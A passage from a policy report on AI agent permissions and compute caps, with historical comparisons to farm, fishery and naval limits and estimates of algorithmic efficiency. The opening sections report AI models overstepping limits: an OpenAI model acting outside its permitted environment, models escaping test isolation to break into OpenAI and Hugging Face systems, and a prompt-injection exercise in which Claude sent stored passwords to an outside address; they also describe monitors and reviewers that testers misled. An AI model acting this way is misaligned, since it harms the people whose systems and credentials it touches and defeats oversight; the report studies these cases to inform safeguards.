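Claude's low scores mostly reflect caution. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The other models had more trouble avoiding the powerful tools. Even with both labels and an instruction, most of them finished fewer than a third of tasks without using one. A company that does not want an agent to use a tool therefore cannot safely leave it available and rely on the agent to avoid it.

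### Access withdrawn and restored

Companies do sometimes take access away, though the clearest documented case concerns a whole model rather than one tool. In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. It paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not anticipated, some of them outside its permitted environment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI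 had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

A second restoration that month went badly. In cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had found and fixed a security problem in early July and then restarted the tests, but the managers responsible did not know how much the models had already been doing. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and has since tightened isolation and restricted internet access. It had studied the model's behaviour before restoring access in the first case, but in the second it had mainly repaired the system the models had exploited.

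Access can also return without anyone deciding to restore it. Claude Code's auto mode suspends a user's broadest standing permissions, such as one for running Python, but leaves them in the settings file. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Fewer requests without a looser limit

Companies can reduce approval requests by letting an agent work freely within set limits. In Claude Code's sandbox, an isolated environment, the agent can read files and change those in its project, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic says the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even when no one is paying attention.

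Some actions still have to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI sends these to its automatic reviewer, a separate agent that judges each proposed action against the user's request and a security policy. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests. OpenAI estimates that, overall, Codex now stops for approval about 200 times less often.

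The reviewer offers weaker protection than the sandbox because it can be wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic gave the testers. It missed 116, while the people missed 910. Auto mode was much better than tired humans, but much weaker than a rule that is always enforced. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

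Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is less certain. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Reviewers have particular trouble when the user has been fooled. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee an innocent-looking prompt that included a step to send stored passwords to an outside address. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's wishes would have little reason to object, because the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would work in such a case.

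Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure each new capability, which is one reason people turn sandboxes off. Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's own security software, a complaint Anthropic's business customers made about Cowork. If an agent keeps asking about routine actions, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox boundary with narrow permissions before making the reviewer more lenient. For example, if the agent constantly needs to write to one temporary folder, the user can add that folder and leave the rest of the disk closed.

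## How farms, fishing fleets and navies worked around capped inputs

Government limits on farmland, fishing boats and warships each capped one input and left the others free, as a ceiling on training compute would. Some of those caps lasted for decades, long enough for economists and historians to work out how far output fell and how much of the intended cut producers offset.

### Input substitution

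Most goods require several inputs. A farmer can get the same harvest by working a large area lightly or a small area intensively, with more fertiliser, more labour and better seed. When a government limits how much land farmers may plant, the crop becomes scarcer and its price rises, so extra fertiliser that would have lost money becomes profitable on the remaining land. Economists use the term "input substitution" for this shift towards uncapped inputs.

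Suppose a farm grows 100 bushels on each of its 100 acres, or 10,000 in all. A new rule takes 20 acres out of use. The farmer works the remaining 80 harder and gets 115 bushels an acre, which comes to 9,200 bushels. The farm has lost 20% of its land but only 8% of its output. To keep producing 10,000 bushels, the farmer would need to raise the yield by 25%, to 125 bushels an acre.

Foster and Babcock model the incentive to raise yields under an acreage cap in *Commodity Policy, Price Incentives, and the Growth in Per-Acre Yields*, using tobacco as the case. In simplified form, a grower's profit on one acre is *PY* − *C*(*Y*) − *r*, where *P* is the price per pound, *Y* the yield in pounds, *C*(*Y*) the cost of growing that yield and *r* the rent for the land. The grower keeps raising the yield until the last pound costs as much to grow as it sells for. A cap on acres raises *P*, so the most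 profitable yield rises too. Growers then bid up *r*, so the extra profit goes to the owners of land that carries the right to grow tobacco.

Under a cap on pounds sold, the grower has to own or lease the right to sell each pound, at some price *q*, so an extra pound earns only *P* − *q*. If tobacco sells for $1.40 and the right to sell it costs 20 cents, the grower stops when the last pound costs $1.20 to produce instead of $1.40. Yields should therefore be higher under a cap on acres than under a cap on pounds.

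Foster and Babcock cite a study of Australian egg farms, where a 1972 quota on the number of laying hens led to 9.5% more eggs per hen.

### Acreage limits on American farms

After the price of American cotton fell from 29 cents a pound in 1923 to 6.5 cents in 1932, the federal government paid growers in 1933 to plough up about 10 million acres, a quarter of the crop then in the ground. Bowers, Rasmussen and Baker (1984) recount in *History of Agricultural Price-Support and Adjustment Programs, 1933-84* that Congress soon doubted that limits on land would be enough. In 1934 it added a heavy tax on any cotton a grower brought in above an individual quota. Supporters of the tax feared that farmers would cultivate their remaining land more intensively and that growers outside the programme would plant more.

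Officials estimated the 1934 cotton crop at 9.2 million bales, 25% below the year before and the second-lowest in 38 years, Time magazine reported. A severe drought had hit the cotton states, so the whole drop cannot be credited to the production controls. After the Supreme Court struck down those controls in January 1936, Congress paid farmers to move land into soil-conserving crops instead. Cotton growers harvested 33.6 million acres in 1937, a fifth more than the average for the previous four years, so the earlier limits had evidently kept some land out of cotton.

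A 1938 law brought back mandatory controls under the name of marketing quotas. Ericksen and Collins explain in *Effectiveness of Acreage Reduction Programs* that the law used this name because the Supreme Court had ruled against controls on production. In most cases the quota was still a limit on acres, and a farmer could sell whatever grew on them. Cotton planting fell below 25 million acres between 1938 and 1942, but production did not fall correspondingly because yields kept rising, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service.

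The same thing happened on a larger scale after the Korean War. New limits cut cotton from an average of 25.7 million acres in 1951–53 to 14.8 million in 1959–65, a 42% reduction. Unsold stocks still reached nearly 17 million bales by the end of the 1965 season, 4.5 million more than that year's total use. Yields were partly responsible, but the government also guaranteed growers a price above the world price, and the law did not let officials reduce acreage further.

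From 1966 the US government set the guaranteed cotton price at 90% of the estimated world level and paid growers directly to idle land. Growers planted 10.3 million acres that year, down from 14.1 million. Helped by poor yields in 1966 and 1967, the government's huge stock was gone by the end of the 1970 season. The acreage limit worked much better once growers earned less from each extra bale.

Corn shows why it is hard to say how much of a rise in yields a cap has caused. Shepherd's *Controlling Corn and Hog Supplies and Prices* (1942) puts the 1929 harvest at about 98 million acres and 25.8 bushels an acre, and the 1939 harvest at about 88 million acres and 29.4 bushels an acre. Acreage fell by about 10%, while production rose by about 3%. But Time reported that farmers planted 25 million acres with new hybrid corn in 1939, and many would have done so without any limit on land. The weather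 also differs from year to year. In *Effects of crop acreage control features of AAA on feed production*, Schultz and Brownlee tried to estimate what Midwestern farms would have grown in 1938–40 without controls, but conceded that the answer ultimately rested on their own judgement.

Ericksen and Collins measured more directly how much idling land reduced the harvested area. They studied the voluntary programmes of 1982–84, when farmers had to idle part of their land to qualify for support. For every 10 acres idled, the harvested area fell by about 7.6 acres for corn and 6.2 for wheat. Economists call the difference between the idled area and the drop in harvested area slippage.

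Farmers who stayed out of the 1982 programme to idle cropland expected it to raise prices, so they planted 9% more corn and 13% more wheat than their official base acreage. Some participants exploited the rules. Wheat growers in dry regions, who already left part of their land unplanted every other year, could count that land as idled. A farm with 200 acres could end up with an official base of 225, because it could use the higher of the latest year's planting and a two-year average for each crop.

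Higher yields were a second reason why idling land cut harvests by less than the share of land idled. Ericksen and Collins report that when farmers idled 10% of a crop's land, the average yield on the rest rose by about 3% for corn, 2% for wheat and 3.5% for cotton. Farmers used more fertiliser and other inputs on the land they still planted, and they idled their worst fields first. One study found that idled corn land was 82% as productive as the land still in use. With both effects included, idling 10% of corn land would have cut the crop by about 5%, and idling 10% of wheat land would have cut it by a little over 4%.

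The effect of idling land depended on the details of each programme. In 1978 corn growers idled 6.1 million acres, but the harvested area rose by 0.3 million acres from the year before, probably in part because growers who planted more corn earned larger payments for idling land. Wheat growers idled almost 10 million acres that year, and their harvested area fell by 10 million. About 70% of wheat land was in the programme, and many farmers could not expand one crop without breaking the limit on another.

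The older limits had no such cross-check, so farmers who could not plant corn, cotton or wheat planted soybeans, sorghum and barley instead. These crops then competed with the controlled ones as animal feed. Ericksen and Collins give this as a main reason the government dropped its corn limits in 1959.

### Tobacco, from acres to pounds

Tobacco offers the best evidence on whether the government should have capped output instead of inputs. Until 1965, growers of flue-cured tobacco, the main type used in cigarettes, faced a limit on acres. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-12* (1965) used average local yields to help convert those allotments into a limit on pounds. Tobacco was also the only crop programme with criminal penalties, and every grower took part, so farmers outside the programme could not distort a comparison of the two limits.

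Foster and Babcock estimated how yields in ten North Carolina counties from 1955 to 1987 responded to land rents, tobacco prices, wages, rainfall and available technology. They measured available technology with an index built from trials at research stations, which let them separate the arrival of better varieties and methods from farmers' decisions to use them.

| | Limit on acres, to 1964 | Limit on pounds, from 1965 |
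|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in tobacco yields, with average rainfall | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Rise in tobacco yields when available technology improved by 10% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Yearly growth in corn yields in the same state | 5.7% | 5.0% |

At the changeover, the expected tobacco yield dropped by 12%, or about 250 pounds an acre, and no later year up to 1987 matched the 1964 yield. Corn yields in the same state, where growers' rules had not changed in this way, kept rising at nearly the old pace. The rent on tobacco land fell from about $579 an acre to $45, in 1977 dollars, because the right to sell tobacco no longer came with the land.

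Some of the slowdown occurred because research stations were also producing improvements more slowly after 1965. Foster and Babcock had to reconstruct the earlier rents from a study of farm returns and a few surveys, so their exact estimates are less reliable than the sudden break in 1965. Even so, the break is hard to explain without the change in the cap. The limit on acres had made land so expensive that growers adopted new methods faster.

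A limit on pounds closed that route, but it did not apply to foreign growers. The government also supported the price with a formula that raised it nearly every year. In 1960 American flue-cured leaf cost 60 cents a pound and Zimbabwean leaf 40 cents. By 2000 the gap had grown to 60 cents, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Tobacco Industry Responding to New Competitors, New Challenges*. The cap still limited American output, but manufacturers bought more foreign tobacco and production moved abroad. Officials based the quotas on expected demand, so they kept reducing them.

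### Boats, tonnage and fishing days

Anyone could fish commercially for salmon in British Columbia until the late 1960s, and there were too many boats for the fish available. Starting with the 1969 season, Canada's government licensed about 5,800 established vessels and admitted no others, under a scheme known as the Davis Plan. Owners could still replace a small boat with a bigger one, so in 1971 the government also limited each vessel's tonnage.

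Fishermen then added more of whatever inputs the rules didn't limit, which fisheries economists call capital stuffing. A boat of fixed tonnage can still carry more gear and a larger crew, or burn more fuel to reach the fish first. Hakai Magazine reports that by the 1980s the province's whole commercial fleet had shrunk by 1,000 boats, to 6,700, but had more capital invested in it. Officials wrote new rules through the 1970s and fishermen found ways around them, while salmon stocks kept declining.

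In *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, Dupont (1989) measured what this cost in lost rent, the income left after an owner has paid the going rate for labour, fuel, gear and the boat itself. Using data on 245 vessels from the 1982 season, she estimated how owners of four types of boat chose their catch and inputs under the limits. She then calculated what the boats would have earned under different rules.

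The vessels in her sample earned about $1.1 million in rent. If owners had been free to choose their tonnage, they would have spent less on substitutes and earned $4.4 million. Substitution was the smallest of the three problems she examined. The whole fleet of 4,528 vessels lost $38.7 million in 1982. Removing 1,004 surplus vessels would have produced a gain of $14.1 million, even with the tonnage limits in place. The largest loss came from the mix of boats. The government in effect reserved part of the catch for each type, which kept less efficient types in business. With the best mix, the fishery could have earned rents worth 42% of its revenue.

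Dupont warns that she may have overstated the losses if crews underreported their catch or if she overestimated the cost of boats. She also found no statistically significant difference between owners' actual tonnage and the tonnage they would have chosen. In Dupont (1991), *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery*, she found evidence of substitution in two types of vessel and questioned whether input limits were useful. Her results suggest that owners got around the tonnage cap less than its critics thought, and that the bigger mistake was licensing far too many boats at the start. In 1982 a royal commission recommended cutting the salmon fleet by half, to about 2,500 vessels, over ten years. Canada began buying back licences under a new plan in 1996, after what the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission describes as crises in both fish stocks and the salmon market.

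Alaska's halibut managers limited fishing time by setting a total catch for the year and closing the season once boats had landed it. Every crew therefore had a reason to fish faster, with more hooks and more deckhands, and faster fishing brought the closing date forward. By the early 1990s the main grounds were open for only a few days a year.

The regional fishery council recommended individual quotas in 1991, and they took effect in 1995, according to NOAA, the US agency that oversees ocean fisheries. Each holder could land a set share of the year's catch at any time in the season. NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024) lists the season as 15 March to 15 November for every year from 1995 to 2001. Crews with their own shares gained nothing by racing each other for fish, so managers could keep the grounds open for eight months without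 losing control of the total catch.

The long season is good evidence that the race ended, but weaker evidence that the fish were better off, because managers limited the total catch under both systems. Individual quotas also suited halibut, as poundage quotas suited tobacco, because officials can weigh the product when the producer brings it in.

### Warships between the wars

Governments that wanted to limit naval power after the First World War could not measure it directly, so they had to cap ships instead. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy began talks in Washington in November 1921 and signed a treaty on 6 February 1922 that limited battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. Cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but each navy could build as many as it liked, according to the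 Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

Britain and the United States received equal allowances of battleship tonnage, and Japan three-fifths as much. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because an arms race would strain the Japanese economy and because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet. For a decade, the cap did what the signatories wanted and effectively stopped new battleship building, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships after Washington*, a history of ship design under the treaty.

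The treaty stopped one naval race but unintentionally started another, as navies put their effort into cruisers instead. *Treaty Cruiser*, an article on the defence website GlobalSecurity, explains that the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became a minimum as well as a maximum. A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser risked meeting a 10,000-ton one at sea, so the largest permitted size became the standard.

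In 1927 the three largest navies met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers. The American delegation wanted to extend the battleship ratios to cruisers, with a ceiling of around 250,000 tons, enough for the number the US Navy already planned to buy. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), Britain wanted 70 cruisers, each smaller than 10,000 tons, to protect its trade routes. To fit 70 ships under the American ceiling, Britain would have had to build them at about 3,600 tons each, and the conference failed.

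The powers succeeded in London three years later, signing a treaty on 22 April 1930 whose limits took effect on 27 October (Ramold 2022, *London Naval Treaty*). The United States could have 18 cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and the treaty also capped the total tonnage of cruisers with smaller guns. Negotiators tried to block substitutions in advance. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* forbids small aircraft carriers to mount guns above 6.1 inches, which would have let them serve as cruisers, and forbids navies to fit landing decks to existing battleships.

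Designers still found ways to build powerful ships within the limits. Japan and the United States both built large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which counted as light cruisers but could fire a great weight of shells. Some navies broke the limit on size. Italy's Zara class was more than a tenth over 10,000 tons, and Japan's Myōkō class was overweight too. Governments declared the tonnage of their own ships, and the treaties provided no inspectors to check.

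The leak is harder to measure for navies than for farms. Historians can count ships and tons, but every leading naval power had signed, so they have no uncapped navy of similar size for comparison. It is also unclear how many cruisers make up for one missing battleship. The record does show that each new limit covered a gap that navies had already used, and that the original cap on battleships held as long as the main signatories stayed in the treaties.

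Japan's naval leaders came to see the Washington treaty's lower tonnage ratio for Japan as unacceptable and demanded equality with Britain and the United States. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and walked out of a conference in London in January 1936. The limits on total tonnage expired at the end of that year. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

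## How AI developers get more from the same compute

A developer limited to 10^26 FLOP can still get better results from that compute by improving algorithmic efficiency. If an old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one needs half as much, efficiency has doubled.

### How fast a fixed cap weakens

To compare efficiency across years, researchers need a single scale for old and new models, because most tests become too easy within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They assume a model's score on a test is *S*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and *S* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty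 scores 50%. They then find the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method.

With the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports their estimate as about a sixfold reduction a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two, and less than 10^24, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, after about two years and seven months.

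Other estimates differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024) found that pretraining became about three times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found slower gains, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise as 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, from a line drawn through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025.

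The table applies these rates to a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | FLOP needed after one year | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Small pretraining runs | 6.7 × 10^25 | 11.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | The largest pretraining runs | 4 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
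| 6-fold | Overall capability | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 10^25 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | Catching up with a level already reached | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 years |

MIRI's figures probably overstate the gain, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests. The figures also come from years when smaller models could learn from larger ones. If every developer obeyed a cap, nobody would train models above it, so developers would have less to copy.

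A cap on compute can slow progress even if it cannot stop it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to Epoch's index, and they assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same. On those figures, the fivefold yearly growth in leading models' training compute adds about 10 points a year, and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency adds about 12. Freezing compute would leave only the 12, so progress would continue at a little over half its former speed. With the older estimate of a threefold efficiency gain, it would continue at about 40%. Both results assume that developers would keep finding better methods as quickly under a cap as they do now, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

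### The evidence of 2026

IT之家 reports that most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with far less. A cap at that level on each training run would therefore have stopped only a minority of the models Anthropic released during a period when METR estimates the company was progressing about twice as fast as before.

According to Kaplan, outsiders have also typically overestimated how much compute the Claude models used. The efficiency studies rely on outside estimates for recent models, so if the true totals were lower, developers got more out of each operation than the studies suggest.

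OpenAI's record of pretraining loss also shows faster progress. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Scaling laws predict that if compute grew at a steady rate and nothing else changed, each year's drop in loss would be smaller than the last. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponent at about 0.093 in small models. With that exponent, ten times as much compute removes only about 19% of that part, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute.

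OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. A compute cap would have prevented some of the fall in loss, but OpenAI has not separated the effects of compute and research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Another worry is that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came in 2024 and would not explain a steep drop two years later.

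### Better methods, longer answers and borrowed knowledge

Developers can get some gains by allocating the same compute better. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 scale. Splitting a network into parts and using only some of them for each token is equivalent to about twice as much compute, and choosing better training text is equivalent to perhaps three times as much.

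Reinforcement learning has added further gains in recent years, as Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 shows. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models that reason at length, such as o1, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The faster rise began at about the time these models arrived.

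The whole acceleration cannot be credited to reinforcement learning, because in those months developers also ran their models on more compute and the models wrote out more of their reasoning. Epoch AI saw no acceleration on one test, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained their models to work under such tight limits.

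A limit on pretraining compute would not cover reinforcement learning, but a cap on all training compute, counted as California's SB 53 counts it, would include it. Under such a cap, a developer could still shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning if that improved the model more. Regulators would find it hard to predict the resulting capability because AI companies have published little about how capability grows with reinforcement learning compute.

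A cap on training compute does not cover inference. A finished model can often do better by using more compute on each question, for example to reason for longer, look up documents or try a problem many times. If a model solves a particular problem in 10% of its attempts and software can check the answers, 20 attempts will produce a solution about 88% of the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that extra inference compute can greatly change how risky a model is without further training.

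Figures from Cunningham and colleagues, based on a 2023 Epoch AI study, imply that running ten times as many copies of a model adds as much useful research work as raising its score by about 8 to 15 points. For comparison, Claude's score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate is rough because it combines studies with different tasks and model generations. Extra copies also cost money every time they run, although *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Aguirre's limit on a model's running speed is one of the few proposed caps that would restrict running more copies.

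Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, also suits a developer with little compute. The stronger model answers many questions, often showing its reasoning, and the smaller one learns to produce similar text. The smaller model's developer does not have to repeat the long search that produced the good answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the resulting model can match a larger one while staying below a regulatory threshold. For a similar reason, fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it.

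Both methods need a capable model to start from. Under a worldwide cap, developers could copy only models that complied with the cap or predated it. Distillation would help smaller developers catch up with the best permitted models, but would do much less to improve those models. Under a cap in one country, developers could copy stronger foreign models, so the cap would weaken faster. Aguirre's rule counts the stronger model's compute too, so inspectors applying it would have to find out where the training text came from, which is much harder than counting chips.

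### Finding better methods takes compute

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a cap could slow the experiments too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

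How much a method helps also depends on the size of the training run. In the earlier study, Ho and others estimated that better methods raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Combined, the changes they tested improved efficiency only 7.9-fold over an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Including published estimates for better text, tokens and network structure brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

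Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger runs. The Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, better methods over the whole period may have given about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips in ten years.

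On this account, part of what looks like steady invention is the Transformer becoming more effective as training runs get bigger, and a fixed cap on compute would end that part. Gundlach and colleagues think regulatory limits could substantially slow progress in methods. Limits could also keep researchers from recognising a good method, because one that works very well at large scale may look ordinary in a small trial.

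Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, at a fixed level of compute, better methods eventually stop adding capability. In their formula, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the methods. If a cap holds *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. The researchers doubt that the limit is this strict in practice. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were getting larger. If they expected compute to stay fixed, they might look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do.

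Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and had to extrapolate to get their largest figures. They did not study reinforcement learning or anything introduced after 2023. Their result is good evidence that a cap would slow efficiency gains, but weak evidence of how much it would slow them at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP.

Inventing a method can also take far less compute than testing it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the research that introduced each of 36 innovations behind two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at peak speed could perform in 11 hours. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP because they only rearranged a calculation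 without changing its result, but testing one of those nine still required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. About half would have been possible with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

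Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed a method held up at scale, so developing these innovations took more compute than the totals show. But researchers short of compute would run smaller trials and abandon bad ideas sooner. The compute used to develop new methods is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow research.

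### Can researchers replace experiments?

A company short of compute for experiments might make up for it with more researchers, or with AI agents doing research. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*, which together produce an amount of research effort, *F*:

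*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The weight *γ* sets how much compute matters. When *σ* is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, and effort can grow without limit. When *σ* is below 1, fixed compute limits effort, however much labour the company adds. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed.

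The next table shows what happens if a cap freezes research compute while AI agents multiply research labour. It weights the two inputs equally (*γ* = 0.5).

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

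Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, *σ* is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily replace each other.

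They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If each new model takes ten times as much compute as the last, so does a full-size trial of a new method. The number of near-full-size experiments a company can run is *E* = *x* × *K*(research) ÷ *K*(training). Here *x* allows for what researchers can learn from smaller trials, so it equals 1,000 if a trial a thousandth of the size is good enough. On this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10. In theory *σ* cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

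Neither estimate is solid. They rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute because that was reportedly OpenAI's ratio in 2024. The exact fraction does not affect *σ*, but any change in it over time would. Fixing the ratio amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

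If the estimate of 2.58 is right, a company whose research compute was capped could hire more people or run more agents and keep most of its pace. Agents also need chips, so a cap on all of a company's compute would restrict them too. If the true value is near zero, freezing research compute would hold back the search for better methods almost completely.

A cap on the size of single training runs would not reduce research compute. By Whitfill and Wu's formula, a company that had to shrink its largest run to a tenth of its size could run ten times as many full-size experiments on the same chips. The same condition that makes a cap on research compute powerful could therefore cause a cap on run size to speed up the improvement of methods. This supports limits such as Larsen and Dean's, which cover all of a company's capabilities research.

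Later work has not settled the value of *σ*. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in compute or staff. By their rough figures, this would require each extra point on Epoch's index to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% a point since early 2025, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. Below 15%, efficiency gains would slow over time if all other inputs stayed fixed, and the sixfold rate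 would not last. However, they think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out that it could reach 15% soon.

An experiment by METR suggests that agents cannot yet replace human researchers by working longer. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human work continued to bring gains.

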